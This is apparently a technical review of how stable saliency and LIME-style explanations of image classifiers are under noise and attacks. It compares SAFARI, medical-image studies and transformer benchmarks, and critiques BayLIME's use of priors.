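| MNIST | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
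| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 40.2 | 314.9 |
| CelebA | 11.3 | 192.2 | 3.6 | 65.6 |

Even with half a million samples, random sampling found changes only 1/17 to 2/5 as large, measured by max-sensitivity, as those the genetic search found. The 50 random copies per image that Yeh and colleagues used probably underestimate the maximum by much more. The genetic search may miss the maximum too, so a bad result proves that a damaging change exists, but a good result doesn't rule one out.

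### Estimating the probability of failure

The probability of failure is the share of altered copies within the permitted distance whose explanations are shifted or stuck. Huang and colleagues treat every copy within that distance as equally likely.

The obvious method is to draw N copies at random and count the failures. If the true probability is p, the relative error of the estimate is about

√((1 − p) / (pN))

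If the failure probability p is 1 in 100,000, estimating it with a relative error of 10% requires about ten million copies (N). With 100,000 copies, the expected number of failures is one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none.

Subset simulation, a method from reliability engineering, breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose F₁ contains all the altered copies, F₂ the copies with r below 0.90, F₃ those below 0.78, and so on until F₆ contains those below 0.40, each time with the prediction unchanged. Every set lies inside the one before it, so

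P(F₆) = P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × P(F₄ | F₃) × P(F₅ | F₄) × P(F₆ | F₅)

If each of the five factors is 0.1, their product is 0.00001. Estimating a probability of 0.1 takes few samples, so the method can estimate each factor separately and multiply the estimates.

In practice, the algorithm chooses the thresholds as it goes. It draws N copies, sorts them by correlation and sets the threshold so that the lowest 10% fall below it. These copies are too few to estimate the next factor, so the algorithm makes new ones from them. It starts at one of them, proposes a small random move and accepts the move only if the new copy is also below the threshold. After 250 proposed moves, the result should be nearly independent of its starting point. Once there are N copies below the threshold, the algorithm sorts them again and sets the next threshold.

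For stuck explanations, the early thresholds apply to J and rise until J reaches zero, which means the prediction has changed. The later thresholds apply to the correlation and rise to 0.60.

If the samples are independent, each factor of 0.1 adds (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N) = 9/N to the squared relative error. Five factors give 45/N, so a 10% error needs N = 4,500 samples per step, or 22,500 in total. Random sampling would need ten million.

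But most of those samples take 250 moves to produce, and each move needs a new explanation to check whether the copy passes. In this example, the first 4,500 copies come straight from random sampling, and the other four steps require 4 × 4,500 × 250 = 4.5 million explanations. At a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the method therefore needs only about half as many explanations as random sampling. The difference is much larger for rarer failures. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the method needs about 20 million explanations by the same calculation, while random sampling would need 10¹².

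The sample counts that Huang and colleagues report also exclude the moves subset simulation makes to generate each new sample. For shifted explanations on MNIST, which have a probability of about 5 in a million, they report 15,000 samples for subset simulation and 11.3 million for random sampling, about 750 times as many. With 250 moves per new sample, subset simulation computes roughly 3 million explanations, so random sampling needs only about four times as many.

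To check their estimates, they compared them with estimates from 100 million random samples. The two agreed closely for probabilities down to a few in 100 million. Failures that rare would occur only a few times in the random samples, so the check is rough for the smallest of these probabilities. It can't cover the much smaller probabilities that make up many of their results. The algorithm stops when its estimate falls below e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

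Computing time depends mainly on the explanation method. Generating 1,000 maps of CelebA faces on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor took 0.06 seconds with gradient × input and 740 seconds with LIME. At those rates, a genetic search of 500 rounds on one face would take about half a minute with gradient × input but more than four days with LIME.

### Which methods were most robust?

On 100 MNIST digits, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had the fewest and mildest shifted explanations, while guided backpropagation and gradient × input did worst. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the reference image, which makes a method less dependent on the gradient at a single point. All the methods had similar results for stuck explanations, though LRP did slightly better.

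Integrated Gradients also had the best average results for shifted explanations on CIFAR-10 in four networks with different architectures, on both the worst-case and probability measures. It did not have the best averages on ImageNet. The next table gives averages over 20 photographs for a Wide ResNet-50-2. FullGrad combines gradient information from all the layers of a network, and Extremal Perturbations searches for the region that most raises the class score.

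| Method | Lowest r, same class | Probability of shift | Highest r, new class | Probability of sticking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | 1 in 100 | 0.46 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.52 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 10⁻⁴³ | 0.94 | 10⁻³³ |
| FullGrad | 0.32 | below 10⁻⁴³ | 0.80 | 10⁻³³ |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.13 | 1 in 75 | 0.96 | 10⁻¹⁴ |

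Grad-CAM and FullGrad rarely shift, but they are more likely than the two gradient methods above them to stay the same when the prediction changes. Counting both failures also reveals the flaw in a constant explanation, which never changes, even when the predicted class does.

The probabilities can be misleading because they come from averaged logarithms. If 19 images have the minimum log probability of −100 and the explanation of the twentieth nearly always fails, the average is still about −95, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹. A user with an image like the twentieth could not tell from the average that its explanation is unreliable.

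*Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (Nur and Sadat, 2024) reports results on 189 ImageNet photographs that seem to show explanations barely changing under attack. Two attacks cut the accuracy of an EfficientNet from 89.94% to 58.73% and 45.50%, respectively. The overlap between the highlighted pixels and the outline of the object fell only from 24.8% to 24.6% for LIME under both attacks, and from 34.7% to 32.8% for Grad-CAM under the stronger one.

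This is weak evidence that the explanations stayed the same, because Nur and Sadat compared each map with the object, not with the original map. If an explanation moves from the left half of a dog to the right half, its overlap with the dog can stay the same even though the two maps share no pixels. The averages also include photographs whose predicted class the attacks failed to change. Nur and Sadat suggest that their measures may be too insensitive.

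### Superpixels and LIME's instability

SAFARI isolates one cause of LIME's instability, which is that LIME normally recomputes the superpixels for each altered image. Huang and colleagues ran LIME with 200 perturbed samples and about 40 superpixels. In one version they recomputed the superpixels, and in the other they kept the original image's superpixels. The table covers shifted explanations.

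| Data set | Superpixels | Lowest correlation | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recomputed | 0.00007 | 69% |
| MNIST | Kept | 0.36 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| CIFAR-10 | Recomputed | 0.0001 | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kept | 0.0004 | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| CelebA | Recomputed | 0.00001 | 1.7% |
| CelebA | Kept | 0.35 | below 10⁻⁴³ |

When superpixels were recomputed after each small random change to a digit, more than two thirds of the changes produced an inconsistent explanation. Keeping the original superpixels almost eliminated these inconsistencies, which supports Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's suspicion that superpixels make LIME particularly sensitive on digits. The problem is probably worst on MNIST because the background is uniform, so faint noise can determine where the superpixel boundaries fall.

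The results also suggest that random masks weren't the main cause of the failures. If each explanation used new masks, the masks would have caused failures with the kept superpixels too.

Taking more samples didn't reduce the probability of failure on MNIST, which was 63% with 50 samples and 73% with 500. On CelebA, the same increase cut the probability from 31% to 0.4%, which conflicts with Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the number of samples matters little. Fifty samples are barely enough to fit 40 coefficients, so much of the 31% was probably sampling noise. Huang and colleagues call the LIME results initial and don't state how many images they used.

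In the CIFAR-10 rows with kept superpixels, the genetic search still found an altered copy whose explanation had almost no correlation with the original's, although the estimated probability of failure was below 10⁻⁴³. Both results can be true because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Shrinking a box in that many dimensions by 3% in each direction leaves only about 10⁻⁴¹ of its volume. A search that moves toward lower correlation can therefore easily find copies that cause failures, even if they fill a negligible share of the space.

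### Worst case, average and probability

Which method ranks first can depend on how the results are summarized. Suppose we make small random changes to an image and measure the correlation between the new and original explanation maps. Method A's correlation is 0.95 for almost all changes, but one in 100,000 lowers it to 0.05. Method B's is always 0.45. Method C's is 0.95 for 70% of changes and 0.35 for the rest. Method A ranks first by average correlation, and Method B by minimum.

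| Method | Average correlation | Worst correlation | Probability below 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001% |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.35 | 30% |

Method A has the best average but also the worst single result. Method B never fails, but only because its mediocre maps all score just above the cut-off; with a cut-off of 0.50, it would fail every time.

The worst case matters most to someone who fears tampering, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Method A would be a poor choice for that person. For a user worried only about accidental noise, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 may be negligible, and rejecting A because of its worst case would give up the most consistent explanations. The average is the easiest to estimate, but it can't distinguish a method whose explanations always change a little from one whose explanations sometimes change completely.

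Averages and maxima of raw distances are also hard to interpret without a reference value for random explanations on the same scale. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) reports a max-sensitivity of 0.11 and an average sensitivity of 0.010 for random explanations, which should count as completely unstable. Both values are close to the perfect value of 0, so a user could easily mistake them for good results. A correlation is easier to interpret because it is close to zero for unrelated explanations.

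A worst-case search can't prove that no damaging change exists, but a certificate can within limits. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, compute one for each pixel. They add random noise to the image many times, explain every noisy copy and mark the top K% of pixels in each map. If a pixel is among the top K% in more than a share τ of the copies, they certify it as important. If it is outside the top K% in more than that share, they certify it as unimportant. Otherwise they give no verdict. The certified label can't change for any alteration of the image whose length, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, is below

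R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on the standard bell curve. For τ = 0.75 this point is about 0.67, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives R = 0.17.

A change of length 0.17 is small for a photograph. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and spreading the change evenly over them alters each by about 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a ninth of one step on a scale from 0 to 255. Adding more noise extends the guarantee to larger changes, but the classifier and the explanation method then have to work on noisier images. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original map, and it holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence because the shares are estimates.

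Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 explanation methods and five ImageNet classifiers. They judged LRP and RISE to have the best balance of certified robustness, fidelity and ability to locate the right object.

Failure probabilities have a different limitation because they depend on which image changes are assumed to be likely. In SAFARI, Huang and colleagues changed each pixel independently and uniformly within a small range. Real disturbances, such as a darker exposure or compression, change many pixels together and can be much larger. A probability of 10⁻⁴³ under this assumption is therefore weak evidence of how often an explanation will change in a hospital.

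### Compression, contrast and speckle in medical images

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic disturbances on retinal scans, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions from MedMNIST. They used four convolutional networks (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and ConvNeXt) and four transformers (ViT, DeiT, PiT and MedViT). They applied eight explanation methods to the convolutional networks and two others to the transformers, but did not include LIME or SHAP.

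The three natural disturbances were lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle (grainy noise from sensors and electronics). The adversarial attack changed no pixel value by more than 2/255. It used gradients to reduce the attributions of the pixels that had been most important, while keeping the prediction the same, and was tested on 100 images per explanation method.

The table gives the average SSIM between the old and new maps for seven of the methods on ResNet50 with skin images. A value of 1 means the maps are identical. Grad-CAM++ refines Grad-CAM by weighting the feature maps differently.

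| Method | Adversarial | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Plain gradient | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Gradient × input | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Repetto and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, while Grad-CAM++ withstands natural noise but not attacks. Integrated Gradients, which did well in SAFARI's tests on small images, is among the weaker methods in their tests. The two studies used different data, attacks and similarity measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a high rank in one doesn't guarantee a high rank in the other.

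SmoothGrad's scores were suspiciously similar, at 0.61 or 0.62 whether the image had slightly less contrast or had been deliberately attacked. Because SmoothGrad uses random noisy copies of the image, a second run on the same image would also give a somewhat different map. If two such runs had an SSIM of about 0.62, run-to-run noise would explain the whole pattern, and the disturbances would have had almost no effect. Repeating SmoothGrad on unchanged images would settle this, but Repetto and colleagues don't report doing so.

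The columns for JPEG and speckle also include images whose predictions changed. ResNet50's accuracy on the skin images fell from 91% to 77% after compression and to 73% with speckle, so the prediction must have changed for at least 14% of the compressed images and 18% of the speckled ones. For those images, it may be correct for the explanation to change too. Contrast is the cleaner test because accuracy was still 90%, but the plain gradient's map had an SSIM of only 0.36 even in that test.

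Besides SSIM and the distance between the maps, Repetto and colleagues introduce a measure called convolution density agreement, or ρ, which is meant to tolerate small movements of a highlight. They average each map over 3 × 3 pixels, rescale it so that its values add up to 1, and treat the result as a probability distribution. Then

ρ = 1 − JSD(Dₐ, D_b)

where Dₐ and D_b are the two distributions and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Under attack, the plain gradient on ResNet50 had a ρ of 0.75, although its SSIM was 0.29. Repetto and colleagues take this as a sign that the map often keeps its overall structure.

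Unrelated maps can score just as high, so a ρ of 0.75 doesn't establish that two maps are similar. If every pixel's attribution is an independent random draw from an exponential distribution, the formula gives about 0.72 before the averaging and 0.96 after it. These values are high only because both maps spread their attributions over the whole image.

### Vision transformers

Repetto and colleagues explained the transformers with AttnLRP and LibraGrad. AttnLRP is a version of LRP for attention layers, which relate image patches to one another. LibraGrad, which they combined with Grad-CAM++, adjusts the gradients inside a transformer. Under attack, the average SSIM ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 for AttnLRP and from 0.27 to 0.59 for LibraGrad, depending on the network and data set.

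AttnLRP's best scores may partly reflect a weak attack. On retinal scans with the ViT, its SSIM was 1.00 under attack but 0.88 with lower contrast. The comparison isn't exact, because lowering the contrast can change pixels by more than the attack's limit of 2/255. Still, the attack could have left the map almost unchanged either because no damaging change exists within that limit or because following the gradient didn't lead to one. A genetic search, which doesn't need the explanation's gradient, could help distinguish the two.

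*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods, including LIME, on one convolutional network and seven transformer-based ones, using the same data and settings for each. The methods ranked differently on the transformers than on the convolutional network. For Grad-CAM++, max-sensitivity was 0.19 on the convolutional network but 17.18 on ViT-B/16, a standard transformer. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary between noisy copies of the image, reached 73.5 on Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows.

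Explanations scaled to length one can differ by at most 2, so these values depend on the size of the attributions as well as on how much the maps change. The ninetyfold increase for Grad-CAM++ may therefore exaggerate the difference a user would see. The medical results don't show a similar gap. Under attack, Grad-CAM++ had an average SSIM of 0.23 to 0.54 on the convolutional networks, no better than LibraGrad's range on the transformers. LibraGrad's adjustment may have removed the cause of the instability, or the gap may depend on the measure.

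Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how much each patch contributes, was among the most stable methods in the benchmark, with a max-sensitivity of 0.090. It was also poor at locating the object. Its formula contains no class score, so it produces the same map of a given image for every class. If an attack changed the prediction but barely changed the attention weights, Attention Rollout would give a stuck explanation, which would score well on max-sensitivity because the map barely changed. Nishankar and colleagues measured robustness only by max-sensitivity, so their benchmark doesn't show how often this happens.

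## What does prior knowledge add to a local explanation?

LIME uses only the random masks of the current run, even when a user has already explained many similar predictions. Zhao and colleagues' BayLIME combines the new samples with a prior estimate of the attributions. This prior can come from earlier explanations, another explanation method or a tool that inspects the classifier. BayLIME keeps LIME's superpixels, masks and weights, and replaces only the final ridge regression.

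### From ridge regression to a weighted average

BayLIME's surrogate is a Bayesian linear regression. It assumes that each classifier output equals the surrogate's prediction plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/α, and that each coefficient lies around a prior mean with variance 1/λ. A large α means the surrogate fits the outputs closely, and a large λ means the user trusts the prior.

Let μ₀ be the list of prior means, one per superpixel. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the outputs by the prior probability of the coefficients. With LIME's weights included, the negative logarithm of the result is, apart from a constant,

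(α/2) Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢᵀβ)² + (λ/2)‖β − μ₀‖²

The first term grows when the coefficients β fit the samples badly, and the second when they move away from the prior mean. The posterior has the shape of a bell curve, so its mean is the β that makes this sum smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(λI + αZᵀWZ)β = λμ₀ + αZᵀWy

and the posterior mean is therefore

μₙ = (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹(λμ₀ + αZᵀWy)

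Now let β_data be the estimate from the new samples alone, without any penalty. It satisfies ZᵀWy = ZᵀWZβ_data, and substituting this into the formula gives

μₙ = Aμ₀ + (I − A)β_data, with A = λ(λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹

The two weights, A and I − A, add up to the identity matrix, so the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate from the new samples. The weights are matrices because the coefficients of different superpixels affect one another. When there are many more samples than superpixels and the kernel is fairly wide, these links are weak, and each attribution is roughly pμ₀ + (1 − p)β_data with

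p = λ / (λ + απN/4)

As in the earlier estimate of LIME's run-to-run noise, N is the number of samples and π their average weight.

If every prior mean is zero, BayLIME's posterior mean equals LIME's ridge estimate with penalty λ/α. LIME therefore already has a prior that every superpixel's attribution is close to zero. BayLIME lets the user replace those zeros with a better guess.

Zhao and colleagues describe λ as the number of data points behind the prior. This description can mislead because p also depends on α. In the earlier example of LIME's noise, the weighted residual variance was 0.02, which gives an α of 50. A λ of 54.8, which they used for one network, would then have the same weight as only about nine new samples. The prior would get 8% of the weight in a run of 100 samples and under 1% in a run of 1,000.

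### Where the prior comes from

BayLIME has three options, which differ in how much the user supplies.

| Option | Prior mean μ₀ | Trust in the prior λ | Precision of the fit α |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | Zero | Fitted | Fitted |
| Partial prior | Supplied | Supplied | Fitted |
| Full prior | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |

To fit λ or α, BayLIME repeatedly updates an initial value, searching for the one that makes the observed outputs most probable. VisuaLIME's *BayLIME extension*, a Python implementation, provides the partial and full options by fixing one or both values in the Bayesian ridge regression from the scikit-learn library. That regression assumes a prior mean of zero. To use another mean μ₀, one can subtract the prior's predictions Zμ₀ from the classifier's outputs, fit the regression to the remainder to estimate how the coefficients differ from μ₀, and then add μ₀ back.

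Zhao and colleagues tried three sources of priors. The simplest is a set of earlier LIME explanations of similar inputs. The average attributions in those explanations become μ₀, and the number of inputs becomes λ. This suits tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. It's harder to apply to photographs, because superpixel 17 may be an ear in one picture and grass in the next. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no agreed rule for which inputs count as similar.

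A prior built by averaging earlier LIME explanations cancels much of their random noise but none of their systematic errors. If LIME fills hidden regions with their mean colour, a plain blue sky will get an attribution near zero in every earlier explanation, even if the classifier relies on it, and the prior will repeat the mistake. It also pulls each explanation towards what is typical. If a classifier recognises most lions by the mane but one lion by a watermark, the prior will lower the attribution of the watermark, which is what the user most needs to see.

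The second source is Grad-CAM. BayLIME averages the Grad-CAM heatmap over each superpixel and rescales the averages to match the size of a linear surrogate's coefficients. For λ, Zhao and colleagues propose

λ = d × √(l·w) / √(i·j)

where the network's last convolutional layer has d channels of l × w values, and the image has i × j pixels. They treat each channel as the equivalent of one perturbed sample and then reduce the count because the channel is much coarser than the image. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 values and takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so λ is 2,048 × 7/224 = 64. The same formula gives 54.8 for InceptionV3 and 68.5 for Xception.

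This λ depends only on the shape of the network, so it is the same whether the heatmap is right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM performed noticeably worse on ResNet-50 than on the other two networks, yet their formula gives it more weight on ResNet-50 than on InceptionV3. A Grad-CAM heatmap also has no negative values, so this prior cannot indicate that a region lowers the class score. Because Grad-CAM needs the network's gradients, BayLIME with this prior no longer works on a classifier that can be reached only through a web interface.

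For classifiers with a planted trigger, the third source is Neural Cleanse, which detects such triggers. For each class, it searches for a small patch that makes the classifier choose that class, and it flags an unusually small patch as a likely trigger. Zhao and colleagues spread the importance of the flagged patch over the pixels around it, because the smallest patch that works may not cover the whole trigger. They set λ to the number of classes, which is 43 for the traffic signs they used.

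### When a prior reduces the error

Suppose LIME's estimate of one attribution has a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, and a method averages that estimate with a prior value, giving each a weight of one half. The prior is the same in every run, so only LIME's half of the average varies, and the standard deviation falls to 0.05. If the prior is exactly right, the mean squared error falls from 0.10² = 0.0100 to 0.05² = 0.0025.

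If the prior is wrong by 0.20, the result is biased by half of that, or 0.10. The mean squared error is the squared spread plus the squared bias, 0.0025 + 0.0100 = 0.0125. The runs vary half as much as LIME's, but their estimates are less accurate on average.

More generally, let σ be the spread without a prior, p the prior's weight and b the prior's error. The prior helps when

(1 − p)²σ² + p²b² < σ²

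which simplifies to b < σ√(2/p − 1). With a weight of one half and σ = 0.10, the limit is about 0.17.

A prior beyond this limit can still help if it gets less weight. With a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the prior that is wrong by 0.20 gives a spread of 0.08, a bias of 0.04 and a mean squared error of 0.0080, which is better than LIME's 0.0100. The best weight is σ²/(σ² + b²), which is 0.2 here. However, nobody can calculate this weight without knowing b, the prior's error, and that requires knowing the right attribution.

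The next table uses the same prior, again wrong by 0.20, and the same λ, but varies the number of samples.

| Samples | Weight of prior | Spread, LIME | Spread, with prior | Squared error, LIME | Squared error, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.0400 | 0.0272 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.0032 |
| 1,600 | 0.06 | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.00063 | 0.00069 |

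With 25 samples, even this poor prior improves the explanation, because LIME's own estimate is worse than the prior. From 100 samples on, the prior makes the explanation worse, but by less as the number of samples grows. Going from 25 to 100 samples cuts the explanation's squared error by more than half but also makes the explanation less consistent, so a user who judged it by consistency alone would conclude that the extra samples had made it worse.

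### Tests of consistency and kernel width

Zhao and colleagues ran each method 200 times on the same input and measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W. The main results are for the Boston house-price data set, which is tabular, with priors from similar houses. LIME's rankings agreed very little with fewer than about 200 samples and agreed more as the number of samples grew. BayLIME without a prior was indistinguishable from LIME, as expected of a ridge regression with a fitted penalty. With a partial or full prior, the rankings agreed more closely, and more so at λ/α = 200 than at 20. Experiments on images with InceptionV3 showed the same pattern.

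In one setting, agreement fell and then rose as the number of samples grew, for the reason given in the table above. With very few samples, the prior dominates, and it never changes. With very many, the data hardly vary. Agreement is lowest when the prior and the data have equal weight.

These results confirm the algebra, but they aren't evidence of better explanations, because a fixed prior raises consistency by construction. Even a prior of random numbers would raise consistency if the user kept the same numbers for every run and set λ high enough.

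The test of kernel width has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues compared eight versions of LIME and BayLIME by how much their attributions changed per unit of width, over 5,000 random pairs of widths. Without a prior, BayLIME was about as sensitive to the width as LIME, but with a partial or full prior it was clearly less sensitive. They attribute this to the prior not depending on the kernel, so that averaging it with the data dilutes the kernel's effect.

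However, the prior's weight depends on the kernel width. A narrower kernel lowers the average weight of the samples, so the prior makes up more of the total. For an image with 60 superpixels, 1,000 samples and λ/α = 20, the prior's share is about 14% at LIME's default width of 0.25 and about 76% at a width of 0.10. If the prior and the data disagree, changing the width can therefore move the explanation most of the way from one to the other. A small change in the explanation per unit of width may only mean that the prior dominated at every width in the range or happened to agree with the data.

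### Does the prior make explanations more correct?

Two further image experiments address fidelity. In the first, Zhao and colleagues used Grad-CAM as a partial prior and compared BayLIME with LIME, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM itself. They explained the predictions of InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50, using 50 to 500 samples per explanation and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs for each sample size. They scored the explanations by the areas under the deletion and insertion curves.

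BayLIME did better than LIME and KernelSHAP, and its gain over LIME was clearest at about 100 to 400 samples. With more samples, BayLIME's scores converged with LIME's because the prior had less weight. Grad-CAM, which doesn't use samples, did best only when the number of samples was extremely small, even below the number of superpixels. BayLIME's gain over LIME is the most practical result in the paper, because a user who is limited to a few hundred queries and has access to the network can get a somewhat better explanation by using a single Grad-CAM map as the prior, which adds almost no computation.

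It's less clear that the content of the Grad-CAM map causes the improvement. With 100 samples and several dozen superpixels, LIME's regression is very noisy, and almost any pull towards moderate values would make it more stable. The comparison did not include a zero prior of the same strength or Grad-CAM values shuffled among the superpixels, either of which would separate the effect of the map's content from the effect of the pull.

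The right answer was known in the second experiment because Zhao and colleagues had planted triggers in two traffic-sign classifiers, using the BadNet and TrojanAttack methods. They explained the classifiers' predictions on 500 images containing triggers and took the prior from Neural Cleanse. The overlap score is intersection over union (IoU). The distance score is the average distance from each highlighted square to the nearest part of the trigger, as a share of the image's diagonal, so lower is better.

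| Classifier | Score | Neural Cleanse | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Overlap | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| BadNet | Distance | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack | Overlap | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack | Distance | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

For BadNet, the detector's patch missed the trigger completely but lay close to it, and spreading the patch's importance outwards made it useful. BayLIME had the best overlap in both cases, but the detector alone did better on distance, so combining the sources didn't improve both scores.

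The gains over LIME are small. Every LIME and BayLIME explanation highlighted as many pixels as the trigger had, so the overlap score (IoU) can be converted into the share of the trigger that the explanation found. An IoU of 0.385 corresponds to 56% of the trigger, and 0.406 to 58%. For TrojanAttack, the IoU rises from 0.599 to 0.637, which corresponds to a rise from 75% to 78%. The paper gives only averages, so it's hard to say how much of this could be chance.

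The conditions were also easier than in ordinary use. Instead of LIME's usual superpixels, Zhao and colleagues used squares of one pixel for BadNet and of 2 × 2 pixels for TrojanAttack, which can match a small trigger closely. Someone who only suspects a trigger wouldn't know its size, so they wouldn't know how many pixels to highlight.

### "Consistently and robustly bad"

A wrong prior gives the same wrong answer in every run and at every kernel width. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that BayLIME might then produce an explanation that is "consistently and robustly bad", but argue that nobody can be certain whether a prior is good, because nobody knows the classifier's true behaviour. In their view "the prior is simply a piece of evidence", and discarding evidence without a sound reason would be unwise. They say the user should leave out a prior, or the new samples, if there is proof that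 it can't be trusted. They add that every Bayesian method depends on good priors, and that choosing a prior because its explanations look right to people would be cheating.

The reply is right that doubtful evidence can be worth using. The prior that was wrong by 0.20 still reduced the error at a weight of 0.2. But this works only if the weight reflects the quality of the evidence. The three rules for λ count similar inputs, channels in a network and classes in a data set, none of which measures that quality. If LIME makes the same systematic error on a hundred similar inputs, λ is a hundred even though the prior is wrong.

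A conflict between the prior and the data can also go unnoticed. The posterior covariance is (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹, which contains neither the prior mean nor the classifier's outputs. With a full prior, the stated uncertainty is therefore the same whether the prior and the data agree or contradict each other. A partial prior is slightly better at revealing a conflict, because α comes from the data and may fall when the prior forces a poor fit.

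Users can check whether the prior conflicts with the data without querying the classifier again. They can fit the surrogate to the same samples with and without the prior, then compare the attributions. If an attribution changes by much more than LIME's usual run-to-run spread, the prior is outweighing the data, and the user should find out why before relying on that attribution.

*ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supplements small tabular data sets, such as those of a small hospital, with real cases from a larger, related data set. It divides the larger set into clusters and picks the one whose central example has the same label as the case being explained and is closest to it. It adds the cases in that cluster to the original case's own nearest neighbours, weights them all by similarity and queries the classifier on each one. The surrogate is therefore fitted only to the outputs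 of the classifier being explained, whereas a BayLIME prior may describe something else. The borrowed cases can still be too unlike the original to help much in explaining it. The method would have the same difficulty with photographs as DLIME, because a given pixel shows different things in different pictures.

### What other researchers found

In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024) tested BayLIME with a Grad-CAM prior on images, using the original code. They explained the predictions of InceptionV3 and ResNet50 on 50 photographs each from Oxford-IIIT Pets and Pascal VOC, and repeated every explanation 20 times. Their consistency score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplies the similarity of the rankings by a factor that falls when superpixels switch between positive and negative attributions.

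*SLICE* (2024) ranked its own method first on every measure, so the table shows how far LIME and BayLIME were behind it. The figures are medians over the 50 photographs, and smaller is better. The consistency figures come from the paper's supplement.

| Photographs and network | Consistency, LIME | Consistency, BayLIME | Insertion, LIME | Insertion, BayLIME | Deletion, LIME | Deletion, BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
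| Pets, InceptionV3 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Pets, ResNet50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| VOC, InceptionV3 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The prior made explanations somewhat more consistent in three of the four settings. In one photograph of an Egyptian cat, LIME marked some superpixels as evidence for the class in one run and against it in another. BayLIME's top superpixels kept the same signs in all four runs shown, though their ranks changed.

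The prior didn't improve fidelity. BayLIME did worse than LIME on insertion in every setting and about as well on deletion. On a related score, the average change in the class probability as superpixels are removed one by one, BayLIME did better than LIME in three settings and equally well in the fourth, so which method does better depends on the measure.

These results support BayLIME less strongly than its own authors' results do, but the test has problems too. Bora and colleagues were promoting a competing method, SLICE, and for the last of these scores they hid superpixels with the same blur that SLICE uses. LIME and BayLIME had computed their attributions with black fill, which put them at a disadvantage against SLICE but affected both alike. Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of ‘SLICE’*, confirmed that SLICE is more consistent than LIME. They questioned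 its advantage in fidelity because LIME's highlighted regions often overlapped more with the outlines of the objects, but this overlap measures agreement with people rather than fidelity.

A test on tabular data contradicts the finding that BayLIME without a prior behaves like LIME. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) explained a neural network on eight data sets and compared repeated runs by cosine similarity. BayLIME with a zero prior was less consistent, scoring between 0.910 and 0.951, while LIME with an ordinary linear surrogate scored between 0.980 and 0.999. But BayLIME's surrogate fitted the network's outputs better on seven of the eight data sets. On the data set closest to images, handwritten digits of 64 pixels each, R² was 0.476 for BayLIME and 0.243 for LIME.

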